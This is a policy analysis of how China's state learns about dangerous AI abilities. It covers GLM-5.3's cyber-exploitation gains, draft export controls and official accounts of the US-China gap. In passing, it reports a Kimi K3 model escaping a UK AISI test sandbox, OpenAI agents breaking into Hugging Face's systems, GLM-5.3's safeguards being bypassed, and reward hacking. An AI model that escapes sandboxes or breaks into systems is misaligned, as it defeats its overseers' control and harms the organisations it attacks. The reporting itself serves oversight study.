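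Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing that month to start an intergovernmental dialogue. Xiao wrote that by early September the Chinese government had still not publicly set out an agenda or specific goals for it, which left the United States to shape much of the discussion. She suggested starting small, with named emergency contacts in each country's relevant agencies who could warn each other of serious AI incidents and newly found flaws.

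When the American and Chinese leaders met in Washington in September, the American side announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The two sides planned to hold their next exchange by November.

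In October China took its clearest step since then, unilaterally proposing its own export ban on AI with strong offensive cyber abilities. If both countries now restrict such models, each will know less about the other's, and the incident channel will matter more.

An incident channel would also have helped little with Mythos itself. Anthropic announced the model's abilities openly, but China lacked the detail it needed to protect its own systems. Providing that detail would mean sharing unpatched flaws with a rival government, which the United States is unlikely to do.

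Chinese models would be hard to verify from outside too. Inspectors need a frontier model's weights, code and training data to check its safety thoroughly. According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese experts fear that joint tests could be used to spy on Chinese companies, while promises without inspection would be hard to trust. Sheehan favours technical talks on how each side tests for dangerous abilities, though he warns that learning how to test for an ability can also help a developer build it.

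A plan presented at the World Internet Conference in November 2025 had already proposed managing frontier AI risks through the United Nations, and it included the early-warning system. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work, with contributions from about 40 experts. According to AI Safety in China, countries would also agree on emergency procedures for catastrophic risks, which could include suspending experiments and halting a model's release.

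The experts complained that only a small group of countries took part in cross-border safety tests. Mythos is an example, because Britain tested it and China read the results. The plan's weakness is that it depends on the country with the most advanced models agreeing to join. But it suits Chinese diplomacy, which prefers the United Nations. Geopolitechs says some analysts worry that a two-power arrangement with Washington would undermine China's claim to speak for developing countries.

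### Real exposure or an argument about control?

The straightforward explanation for the official concern is that China's own systems are vulnerable. Anthropic says Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and Chinese offices and factories run many of the same programs. If the model really found weaknesses in classified American systems within hours, Chinese officials have no good reason to assume their own are safer.

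China is also outside Project Glasswing, the group that gets early help. It benefits when members repair software that everyone uses, but the named members have no obvious reason to examine Chinese operating systems or industrial software. Even a published repair carries a risk, because attackers can study it and attack anyone who has not yet installed it. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, speculated that by the time a Chinese laboratory had a model like Mythos, other countries might have patched their systems while China's remained the most vulnerable to criminals.

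The other explanation is that Mythos gives Chinese officials a useful argument against American control of technology. Chen warned that countries with a lead in AI may invoke national security to impose controls, monopolise standards and build closed systems, according to The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*. Mythos, a powerful American model that Chinese defenders are not allowed to use, is a good example of what he described. In Cowhig's (2026) translation, Chen also calls AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers". His article appeared eleven days before the planned meeting in Washington.

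Chen's choice of examples supports this reading. He named two American models and no Chinese ones, although CAICT had found that Chinese open-source models often wrote working attack code for people without expertise. Martin also notes that Chen did not discuss China's own offensive cyber operations.

The two explanations are compatible, since officials who worry about exposure also have good reason to make the political argument. But worry about exposure should lead officials to give orders to the people who run infrastructure, as Singapore's Cyber Security Agency did when it asked the boards of all critical infrastructure operators to reassess their defences against AI-driven attacks. Chen and Wang made general appeals, and Chen's remedies, such as closer coordination between departments and faster legislation, are mostly for the government itself to carry out. On this evidence, the political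 argument looks at least as important as the practical worry.

The October draft export ban suggests that officials see dangerous cyber abilities as more than a talking point, since they would otherwise have little reason to accept Chinese companies losing foreign customers. The draft may also be a response to American controls, but it covers abilities such as escaping from a sandbox, which Wang had described as a danger six weeks earlier.

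## GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3: what the state learns about Chinese developers

On 14 August 2026 the Beijing developer Z.ai announced a new flagship model, GLM-5.3, but held back its weights. Z.ai said the model had become so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company needed about two weeks to test it and strengthen the safeguards. Chinese officials could only read about Claude Mythos, but they can question Z.ai, so GLM-5.3 is a better test of what the state learns when it can question the developer.

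### An ability that grew faster than its developer expected

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. The gains came entirely from post-training, a later stage in which a model is rewarded for solving practice tasks. In its model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai writes that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up post-training. The table shows the company's own results.

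| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Find and confirm known flaws in software | 77.2 | 84.5 | 83.8 |
| ExploitBench | Turn a known flaw into a working attack | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 |
| ExploitGym | Complete attack tasks within six hours (869 tasks) | 39 | 130 | 247 |

On these figures, GLM-5.3 was about as good as Fable 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them. However, its exploitation scores had risen much faster, and it completed more than three times as many ExploitGym tasks as its predecessor.

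Z.ai calls GLM-5.3's hacking ability "emergent", which is only partly right. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company deliberately trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. The most plausible account, from *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* by the American education company DeepLearning.AI, is that Z.ai wanted a model that finds flaws but did not intend its ability to exploit them to grow as much as it did.

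A regulator who estimates danger from a model's size would not have distinguished between the two models, because they have the same number of parameters, about 750 billion.

### Who decided, and who ran the tests

Z.ai presented the delay as its own decision. Neither the model card nor the reports in Axios and KrASIA, a business news site, mention a ministry, regulator or state institute that ordered the delay, joined the tests or approved the release. If the state had a role, Z.ai has not made it public.

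Staff at CAICT or CNCERT could have tried GLM-5.3 two weeks before its weights came out, because Z.ai sold API access from the day it announced the model. Z.ai also has to file any service it offers to the mainland public, but the filing standard would not have measured the ability that worried the company.

The safety tests are mostly private. DeepLearning.AI describes two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, and KrASIA reports that Z.ai at first limited the most sensitive cyber functions to selected partners and verified users. The model card details GLM-5.3's capabilities, down to the time limits and software settings of each test, but it contains no results from the safety evaluation, such as how often the model refuses to write an attack.

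Z.ai published some of what it found with the model's help. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that the company worked with unnamed security teams in China and found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. When Z.ai announced the model, it had publicly disclosed only 53 of them because it was still notifying the projects. According to the article, 1,097 of the flaws are of medium to high severity, but Axios describes over 1,000 as critical or high.

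Those undisclosed flaws may be the most valuable information in the episode. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report flaws in their own products to MIIT within two days. Z.ai did not make the 269 projects, so that duty probably falls on others. But if any of Z.ai's partners was a state-linked team, that team would have known about thousands of flaws before most users could fix them.

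A researcher at Concordia AI told Reuters that Z.ai was the first Chinese laboratory he knew of to publicly justify delaying a release on safety grounds, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. In 2023, Chinese companies postponed chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI, according to a Reuters report in The Standard (2026). The regulator caused that earlier delay, and its rules mainly concerned content.

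Z.ai published the GLM-5.3 weights on 28 August, according to KIberblick's German article *GLM-5.3* (2026). KIberblick writes that an announced date had already passed, but 28 August is exactly two weeks after the announcement, so any delay was probably short. GLM-5.3 does not use the permissive MIT licence that covered GLM-5.2.

### What the two weeks achieved

Z.ai argues that defenders need open models as much as attackers do. A good example is Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in by OpenAI's agents after the safeguards on American models got in the way. A maintainer of free software who cannot get into Project Glasswing can download GLM-5.3, or ask Z.ai to scan the code under a programme it launched on the same day.

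Z.ai acknowledged that it cannot control how people modify or use the model once the weights are public. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their requirement that organisations register for their most cyber-capable models, whereas Z.ai's restriction on the weights ended after 14 days.

On 17 September the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, found in their own tests that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards most of the time. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, and it chose both the tests and the comparison with Claude. But anyone can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the tests, so Anthropic would risk being caught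 if it made a false claim.

If Anthropic is right, the delay let some software projects start repairs early but did little to make the released model safer. Two weeks is also a short time to repair thousands of flaws. A Chinese regulator would have wanted to know how well the safeguards worked before 28 August, because nobody could recall the model after that date.

### Kimi K3 and the search for a Chinese finding

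In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing developer Moonshot AI, got past a sandbox in which the UK AI Security Institute was testing it, according to researchers cited by The Standard.

The report mentions no Chinese body with a comparable result. Shanghai AI Laboratory had tested a Moonshot model in its February 2026 edition, but K3 did not come out until July. CAICT had added loss of control to its benchmark but had published no results on it by April. TC260's Framework 3.0 describes such escapes but names no model. A state institute may well hold an unreleased result on K3, since CAICT usually hides the names of the models it tests.

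At the CAC's press conference on 1 September, Wang Lihong warned of sandbox escapes but cited no Chinese model. Either her office did not know of the British finding or she chose to leave it out.

Moonshot did not respond when Reuters asked for comment. In late October, Concordia AI's newsletter reported that Kimi was curbing cyber offence. This came about two weeks after the government proposed banning exports of AI with strong offensive abilities. Tencent cut cyber functions from its own model in the same period. The export proposal therefore seems a likelier cause than the British test, though Moonshot may have had both in mind.

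K3's results on other tests were less alarming. DeepLearning.AI reports that American and British government testers jointly evaluated the model in July on the 41 tasks of ExploitBench. K3 never reached the most severe outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards switched off, reached it about 20 times on average. CAISI calls the evaluation preliminary and based on a small set of benchmarks. The two findings are compatible, because a model that is poor at building attacks may still find a gap in a particular test environment.

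### What Chinese developers promise and what they publish

The main public promises by Chinese developers are the safety commitments that the AIIA published in December 2024. Seventeen companies signed at first, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. They promised to look for serious risks by attacking their own models, to give staff responsibility for safety, and to be more open about what their models can and cannot do. In 2025 the AIIA expanded the text to focus more on frontier risks. By January 2026 there were 22 signatories.

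A company could keep all of these promises without publishing any results about dangerous abilities. GLM-5.3's model card lists the model's exploitation scores next to those of stronger American models, but it includes almost nothing about the model's safeguards.

Most releases come with even less. SemiAnalysis found public safety results for only 3.6 percent of the releases it counted. Many of these were probably minor versions or small models, so the figure may exaggerate how little developers publish about the safety of their flagship models.

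Published safety frameworks, which state what abilities would lead a developer to tighten safeguards or stop, are also scarce. OpenAI and Anthropic both have one. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* may be the closest Chinese counterpart with a developer's involvement. Three Z.ai employees contributed to it alongside Concordia AI, but that does not make it company policy, and neither Z.ai's model card nor the coverage of the launch cites it as the reason for the delay.

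Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, argues in AI Under Heaven's *The World AI Conference, UK AISI Tests the Frontier, and Kimi-K3* that American controls have left Chinese laboratories short of chips, so they use more of what they have to build models and less to test their safety. He adds that the laboratories' internal testing is opaque. The shortage is real, but it does not fully explain the limited safety testing of GLM-5.3. Z.ai ran the model through 1,507 CyberGym tasks with no time limit, so it had enough compute to measure how well the model attacks software, and testing refusals takes far less.

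Some Chinese developers appear to be doing more safety work internally. In October Colville reported that ByteDance was expanding its safety testing, and Concordia AI reported that the company had a new safety department. Concordia AI also described how DeepSeek handles reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a loophole to earn the reward without doing the task.

### What outsiders have measured

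Foreign governments and competitors have published a good deal about the cyber abilities of Chinese models.

| Developer and model | Tester | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, GLM-5.2 | CAISI, July 2026 | Similar in cyber ability to a leading American model released about four months earlier, with "mixed" safeguards and security |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.2, and DeepSeek, V4-Pro | UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Four to seven months behind leading closed models in cyber ability, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025 |
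| Moonshot, Kimi K3 | CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Far behind the best closed models at building attacks |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.3 | CAISI and Anthropic, September 2026 | The most cyber-capable open-weight model, with weak safeguards |
| Alibaba, Qwen3.8-Max | Z.ai, August 2026 | 78.5 on CyberGym, against 84.5 for GLM-5.3 |

The American and British governments reached nearly the same estimate of how far GLM-5.2 trails the frontier in cyber ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) likens the model to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a range for the lag that starts at four months. According to Colville, the British testers also found that DeepSeek often complied with a request it had refused when they repeated it.

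Alibaba is the least well covered of the four developers in the table. Its figure there comes from a competitor with a reason to make its own model look good. CAICT's coding test included older Qwen models but kept the ratings anonymous. Concordia AI's platform also covers Qwen, but it measures the general level of risk and gives less detail than CAISI about what the model can do.

In July, an official in Beijing who wanted to know how dangerous GLM-5.2 was could have started with CAISI's 21-page report or asked Z.ai. Z.ai's answer would have been more detailed but perhaps less frank.

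### The export controls proposed in October 2026

The draft export controls of 16 October would extend China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. The Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology would ban 14 of the 40 listed technologies and require a licence for the other 26. The 17 entries that do not concern AI cover biomedicine and solar power.

China has used this catalogue since 2001, in recent years mostly for materials and processes that other countries depend on, such as rare earths, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). AI models are different because a company can export one by uploading a file. The draft treats different ways of sharing a model differently:

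| Proposed treatment | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Ban | AI above set thresholds for writing and running malicious code, evading defences, escaping sandboxes or copying itself; models trained on "core data", whose leak could gravely harm the state; advanced agents for the military, core government work or critical infrastructure |
| Licence | Weights, source code and design of frontier models; AI that finds and exploits software flaws; advanced agents; AI chip designs; technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips |
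| Automatic licence | Open-source releases of restricted technology, and some deployments on servers that the Chinese provider owns abroad |
| No licence | Use through an API, a website or an app, and open-source technology that is already public |

The rules therefore cover open weights, but give them a fast track through automatic licensing. Concordia AI summed up the rules as "not the end of open weight". Colville reports that the ministry's spokesperson described automatic licensing as "immediate reporting and export". Nobody knows how quickly licences will be issued, since China has no established automatic licensing procedure for technology. For imported goods, an automatic licence usually takes ten working days.

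A frontier model needs a licence if it meets any one of the draft's tests for computing power, size or ranking. According to ChinaTalk, no Chinese model released by 20 October is thought to have reached the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the largest had used about a fifth of that. Only four, including Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, had the two trillion parameters that the size test requires, and none of the four came from Z.ai or DeepSeek.

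The top-ten test is the broadest and vaguest. A model can meet it on overall performance, special skills, number of calls, training efficiency or safety. Taken literally, the test would require a licence for a developer whose model ranked ninth in the world for safety. The draft does not specify which rankings count, and rankings often differ.

GLM-5.3 is already public and falls outside the draft rules. A successor with the same 750 billion parameters would fall below the size threshold, as GLM-5.3 would have, and probably below the computing threshold too. Officials would have to identify it through a leaderboard or the separate entries for cyber abilities. Those entries are the part of the draft best suited to such a case because they depend on what a system can do.

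The ministry gave safety as its reason for the controls. In The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson cites the danger that malicious groups could attack infrastructure, the defence industry or government systems, and the need to keep AI under human control. ChinaTalk divides the controls into those that mainly protect intellectual property and those that mainly protect state security, and it puts frontier models in the first group. That seems right, because a rule based on parameter count protects valuable technology whether or not it is dangerous. The ban on sandbox escape, however, has little commercial purpose.

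There were earlier hints that openness had limits. Xi Jinping endorsed "open source and openness" in Shanghai in July, and two days later Alibaba announced that Qwen3.8 would be open-source, although the previous version was closed. Colville pointed out at the time that the slogan was old and broad, which left room to exclude frontier models. After the October proposal, Alibaba released its next flagship without its weights.

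The consultation closed on 15 November. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's guide dated 20 November, still treats the list as a proposal. The Russian technology site CNews, citing Reuters, reports that the government could approve the list before the end of 2026.

### What registration and licences would tell officials

One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies with the Ministry of Commerce, including transfers already under way, according to National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026). ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the catalogue and concludes that the government wants better data before it decides what to license.

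A company has to register when it sells ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it to a foreigner, or comes under foreign control. The last trigger would have applied to Manus, a Chinese agent company that moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to be bought by Meta. A Chinese security review later reversed the deal. The ministry can add other triggers.

The form has fields for the recipient, the user and end use, the technology code, the level of secrecy, and exports made without a contract. ChinaTalk thinks this last field may refer to open-source releases and to code shared within a corporate group. Akin notes that the scope of the duty to register remains unsettled, so a developer about to upload weights cannot be sure whether it applies.

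If a company in Z.ai's position had to register or apply for an automatic licence, the Commerce Ministry would learn of a powerful model before it became public. This would be new, because in August nothing in the filing system clearly obliged Z.ai to tell anyone about the upload. Colville thinks the ministries mainly want to monitor open-source releases, though they could later use the same procedure to delay or block one.

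However, the fields ChinaTalk lists do not include safety tests. An official could learn the model's size and likely users without learning that its exploitation scores had doubled since the last version.

The banned category could produce that information, since nobody can tell whether a model exceeds a threshold for escaping sandboxes without testing it. It is unclear who would do the testing. Developers who judge their own models would have a reason to test less, because thorough testing could show that they may not release the model abroad. An outside tester such as CAICT would remove that incentive, but it would need time with the weights before release, and a licence that takes days leaves little time for testing.

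It is also unclear who would see the results. The CAC reviews filings, MIIT supervises CAICT, and the Commerce Ministry would hold the licence applications. None of the public rules reviewed here requires them to combine their information. The Commerce Ministry could therefore have evidence of a sharp rise in a model's cyber ability while CNCERT learned of it from an American website.

The rules also leave out much of the developers' business. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, notes that foreigners could still use Chinese models through APIs, websites and apps. A developer that stopped publishing weights and sold only this kind of access would not need a licence for it, so the ministry might learn less about that company than about one that publishes its weights.

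### Domestic and foreign developers compared

The Chinese state may have more power over Chinese developers but be able to read more about the dangerous abilities of foreign developers' models. The table lists the main points for and against this view.

| | Chinese developers | American developers |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power to demand information | Inspectors can question providers of public services about training data and algorithms, and exporters must register listed technologies | Almost none, unless a company launches a service in mainland China |
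| Access to the model | Officials can download open weights, and can ask for access to closed models | Paid access to some models, which developers try to deny to Chinese users, and none to restricted ones such as Mythos |
| Published safety tests | Rare from developers, mostly anonymous from CAICT, more detailed from Shanghai AI Laboratory and foreign testers | System cards, reports by partners and tests by the UK AI Security Institute |
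| View of training and internal use | No routine reporting duty, though officials can ask | Only what companies, their testers or the press disclose |

The claim is correct about power, with a qualification. Article 19 of the generative AI rules gives inspectors a right to explanations, but it doesn't specifically mention cyberattacks, and there is no public case of an inspector using it to ask about them. The power gives the state information only if officials use it. They may do so privately, and companies that depend on the state's goodwill would probably answer informal questions too.

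Chinese officials can read more about Mythos than about GLM-5.3 in what the developers themselves publish. Anthropic published a long system card for Mythos, which it would not sell to the public, while Z.ai published a page of scores for GLM-5.3, which anyone can download. Foreign assessments narrow the gap. By the end of September, an official could read American assessments of GLM-5.3's attacks and safeguards, based on tests of the model itself. For Mythos, the same official had to rely on Anthropic, its partners and the British government, none of whom would hand over the model.

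Testing a model reveals more than reading about it, and Chinese state institutes can test GLM-5.3 without asking Z.ai. They can run it on their own computers, remove its safeguards, retrain it and try it on Chinese industrial software. They can do none of this with Mythos. The government can therefore learn as much about the dangerous abilities of open-weight Chinese models as CAISI does, provided that it pays for the tests. The institutes' publications do not make clear whether it has done so.

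The claim is strongest for closed Chinese models, which may become more common if Alibaba's latest release signals a trend. An institute would need the company's cooperation to test a closed model without its safeguards, and foreign testers could not download the weights. Officials could then lose both the public reports and the outside checks on these models, and would have to rely on their right to ask companies for information.

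Both columns are weakest on training and internal use, though American companies have recently disclosed more. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, for example, outside investigators published an account of how OpenAI's agents had behaved. China's incident rules concern harm to the state, society or economy within China. If a Chinese developer's agents broke into a foreign company's systems, the rules probably would not apply, and the CAC might first hear of the break-in from the victim.

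## Official and state-media accounts of the gap before DeepSeek

Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group says China's leaders thought the dangers of AI were remote while Chinese models lagged behind American ones. If she is right, their view of the gap affected how closely they watched for risk. Between the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and DeepSeek's release of its R1 model on 20 January 2025, ministers, state institutes and delegates to the annual parliamentary meetings often discussed the gap with the United States. Many admitted that China was behind, but they measured the gap in very different ways.

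### Two shocks and a minister's answer

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and a month later OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Chinese commentators asked why the breakthrough had not come from China, according to *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues. The Chinese government's 2017 AI plan aimed to make the country a leading centre of AI innovation by 2030.

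Wang Zhigang, then the science minister, compared AI development to football on 5 March 2023, on the sidelines of the legislature's annual session. All football is dribbling and shooting, he said, but it is not easy to be as good as Messi. Science and Technology Daily's *Facing the Difficulties of Basic Research, Using Messi to Explain ChatGPT* (2023) quotes him as saying that China had worked on AI for many years and had results to show, but that whether it could match OpenAI's results "还要拭目以待" ("remains to be seen").

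State media gave foreign readers several versions of these remarks. Global Times' *China has done a lot of planning, research in AI chatbots* (2023) quotes Wang as saying that "there may still be a lot of work to be done", which is blunter than his Chinese wording. CCTV+, the state broadcaster's English service, ran his explanation of why ChatGPT was technically hard under the headline *China to expand AI application scenarios to serve social, economic development* (2023). China Daily led with ethics in *Minister calls on scientists for responsible use of AI* (Zhang, 2023).

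Other senior figures talked more about what AI would do for the economy than about who was ahead. Vice Minister Wu Zhaohui said in the summer of 2023 that ChatGPT would bring a "new industrial revolution", according to *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development*, a translation by the American think tank CSIS. Premier Li Qiang's work report of March 2024 launched the "AI Plus" initiative to spread AI through industry. China Daily's summary of it contains goals but no estimate of the gap.

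Li may have heard a franker assessment in private. Researchers at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence reportedly warned him of "a serious lack of self-sufficiency" because Chinese developers depended on open models such as Meta's LLaMA. This account comes from a short second-hand report, Nover's *China worries about falling behind on AI*, so the exact wording is uncertain.

### How the state institutes counted models

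The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, which belongs to the science ministry, published a map of China's large models in late May 2023. It counted 79 models with more than one billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. China Daily reported the count with the standard caveat "据不完全统计" ("according to incomplete statistics"). Beijing had 38 of the models and Guangdong 20, and more than half of the 79 were open source.

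The map also compared China with the United States year by year. The yearly figures below come from the Reuters report *China launched 79 AI large language models since 2020* (Li and Baptista, 2023), and the running totals are sums of those figures.

| Year | New in China | New in the US | Running total, China | Running total, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2 | 11 | 2 | 11 |
| 2021 | 30 | 30 | 32 | 41 |
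| 2022 | 28 | 37 | 60 | 78 |
| 2023, to late May | 19 | 18 | 79 | 96 |

Zhao Zhiyun, the institute's director, said that the United States had always ranked first in the number of models and that China was now growing in step with it, according to Gao (2023) in a Shanghai newspaper. The first claim is true only of the running totals, since China matched the United States in new models in 2021 and was one ahead in early 2023. The second is generous, since the American lead in the running total grew from 9 models at the end of 2021 to 17 in May 2023.

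Zhao was less upbeat about quality. She said that China still had to narrow the gap and that cooperation between universities and companies was declining (Cheng, 2023, *China making headway in large-scale AI models*). In the same article, the investor Kai-Fu Lee warned that open-source models would become a "ceiling" for the Chinese companies that relied on them.

In the best-known global count, a white paper of July 2024, CAICT put the number of large models worldwide at 1,328. China had 36 percent of them, or about 478, second to the United States, according to China Daily (2024). Another China Daily item on the white paper, *Report: China Has 36 Percent of the World's Large AI Models* (2024), adds that China had 15 percent of the world's nearly 30,000 AI companies and the United States 34 percent. Neither account explains what CAICT counted as a large model or whether it counted new versions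 of old models separately.

Other Chinese counts from the period are hard to reconcile:

| Who counted | What they counted | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Institute of Scientific and Technical Information | Over one billion parameters, 2020 to May 2023 | 79 |
| CCID Consulting, linked to an MIIT institute | Launches from 2019 to July 2023 | 130 |
| Beijing's science and technology commission | At least one billion parameters, to October 2023 | 254 |
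| CAICT | Share of a global total, published in July 2024 | About 478 |

CCID Consulting found that Chinese developers launched 64 models between January and July 2023, or 67 percent of the world total, according to BIIA (2023), an association of business information companies. The science ministry's institute had found 19 by late May. If both counts were right and used the same definition, Chinese developers launched 45 models in about two months. Developers did rush to launch models that summer, but CCID Consulting probably also used a looser definition. China was nearly tied with the United States in the institute's count but had a large lead in CCID Consulting's, probably in part because of this difference in method.

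### Nineteen models against eighteen

By the institute's count, China released 19 large models in the first five months of 2023 and the United States released 18. OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, and Chinese companies spent the following year trying to match it. A year after GPT-4's release, Liu Qingfeng, the chairman of iFlytek, one of China's leading AI developers, still hoped to reach its level within six months.

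The map counted GPT-4 the same as any model just above one billion parameters. ChatGLM-6B, one of three models or model families that Zhao named as influential among open-source developers, has about six billion. A count with such a low threshold mostly measures how many organisations can afford to train or adapt a small model.

Regulators' approvals are a stricter count, though they measure compliance. The first eight approvals came in August 2023 and the list later grew to 117, according to MERICS, which adds that many Chinese models relied on open-source development frameworks. State media still kept citing the larger numbers. By August 2025, a state newspaper reported that China led the world with more than 1,500 models (Song, 2025, *China Tops Global AI Model Count with over 1,500 Large Models Released*).

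### Patents, tests and computing power

China looked even stronger in patents. *Sora's Surge* (Shan, 2024), a commentary from the National University of Singapore, cites Stanford figures showing that China accounted for 51.69 percent of the world's AI patent applications in 2021, against 20.81 percent for the United States and Europe together. Those applications predate ChatGPT and cover every kind of AI. In the next year's Stanford index, cited by the University of Hong Kong's business school, China again ranked first in patents, while the United States stayed well ahead in developing foundation models.

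Benchmark scores could have shown the gap directly if testers had compared Chinese models with American ones. In August 2023, a Xinhua research institute put 500 questions to Chinese chatbots and found "marked progress" since June. It measured them against a person with higher education, and all of them still fell short, according to the summary of the Xinhua Institute's *AI Large Model Experience Report 2.0* (2023). The summary ranks iFlytek, Baidu, SenseTime and Zhipu on different strengths but does not mention an American model, so readers could not learn from it how the Chinese chatbots compared with GPT-4.

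Companies did publish comparisons with GPT-4, usually favorable to their own models. In January 2024, iFlytek claimed that its model beat GPT-4 Turbo in language understanding and mathematics, and had reached 91 percent of the level of OpenAI's most advanced model in handling images and other media. *Riding the AI wave* (Cheng, 2024), in China Daily, repeated the claim without mentioning an outside check.

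Official figures for China's computing power were modest. MIIT put China second to the United States in 2023, with 197 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion operations per second). Estimates of the number of chips varied widely. Zhou Hongyi of the security company 360 thought that China had about 500,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train models, and that Meta or Microsoft might each buy millions. China Daily's article, which cites the founder of the start-up Baichuan on OpenAI's plans, gives China "several thousand". The lower figure is plausible only for a single cluster, if at all.

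### Sora and the size of the lag

In mid-February 2024, OpenAI presented Sora, a model that makes realistic videos from written descriptions. Within days, the question "Has Sora once again widened the gap between Chinese and American AI?" was trending on Weibo, China's main microblogging site.

Global Times published three English articles on the subject in eight days. The first, *Sora showcases potential of AI technology* (2024), has a subheading describing China and the United States as "neck and neck" in different aspects of AI. But in the text, Zhou Hongyi estimates that Chinese models are close to GPT-3.5 and a year and a half behind GPT-4. If they were close to GPT-3.5, the year and a half is plausible, because GPT-3.5 had reached the public with ChatGPT about 15 months earlier. Liu Wei, a Beijing professor who takes part in AI talks with Americans, expected the American lead in software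 and hardware to grow, but thought China was ahead in applications and data.

Three days later, an opinion piece, *The initiative for China's AI development is in the hands of China* (2024), conceded that China's generative models were "obviously falling behind" and told readers not to lose confidence. In the third article, *Chinese firms can narrow AI gap with US* (2024), Zhou said Chinese companies could close the gap in one to two years once they knew which technical direction to take. He added that China could work out how to catch up only if it admitted it was behind.

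The subject then came up at the "two sessions", the annual March meetings of the legislature and of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body to which Zhou belongs. The Chinese-language Global Times asked three delegates how large the gap really was. Xu Jiuping, a professor at Sichuan University, answered "1年以上的差距" ("a gap of more than one year") and wanted China to face up to its shortages of funding and talent. In support, the newspaper cited 2023 venture capital investment in AI of 70 billion dollars in the United States and 15 billion in China. Zhao Xiaoguang, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, saw gaps in computing and algorithms but expected a Chinese hit application soon.

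Liu Qingfeng gave the most detailed forecast. He expected iFlytek to reach GPT-4's then-current best level within six months, but warned that the release of GPT-5 could increase the lag to more than a year. He thought China could catch up in one to two years with enough money, data and chips.

Some of these numbers describe the present lag and others the time needed to close it. Liu's six months was a target for catching up. If iFlytek had met it in September 2024, it would have matched GPT-4 a year and a half after OpenAI first released it, the same as Zhou's figure. Only Liu's comparison with OpenAI's later improvements to GPT-4 would give a shorter lag. None of the speakers described a test that would show whether a Chinese model had caught up.

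### Does the audience explain the tone?

If Chinese outlets were simply presenting a stronger China to foreigners, their English articles should be more optimistic than their Chinese ones. The "neck and neck" subheading and Liu Qingfeng's remarks both fit this pattern. Liu told China Daily's English readers that it was "impossible for the country to be left with a huge gap", while Global Times published his warning about GPT-5 in Chinese.

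Most of the other evidence does not suggest that accounts were franker in Chinese than in English. Zhou was as blunt in English as anyone was in Chinese, and the English version of Wang Zhigang's remarks was franker than the original. Liu Dongmei, the Party secretary of a state institute for science strategy, told China Daily that American companies such as OpenAI "的确走到了领先位置" ("have indeed taken a lead") in foundation models, and the newspaper printed the sentence in both languages. The interview's date is uncertain, but she mentions Sora, so it took place in or after February 2024.

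Some of the most positive accounts were written in Chinese for domestic readers. Like the Xinhua institute's test, the official *National Informatization Development Report (2023)*, published in 2024, reports achievements, celebrating the move from a "百模大战" ("war of a hundred models") in research to "百花齐放" ("a hundred flowers blooming") in applications.

Speakers' accounts of the gap seem to depend more on what they wanted than on their audience. According to China Trade News (2024), Liu Qingfeng asked the legislature in 2024 for a national plan on artificial general intelligence to narrow the gap in general-purpose models, covering domestic computing power, shared data, evaluation standards and training. But Liu also had a model to sell, and told the same newspaper that iFlytek led the domestic field. Zhou had also cited the gap to support a proposal in 2023, when he called for China to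 build its own counterparts to OpenAI and Microsoft.

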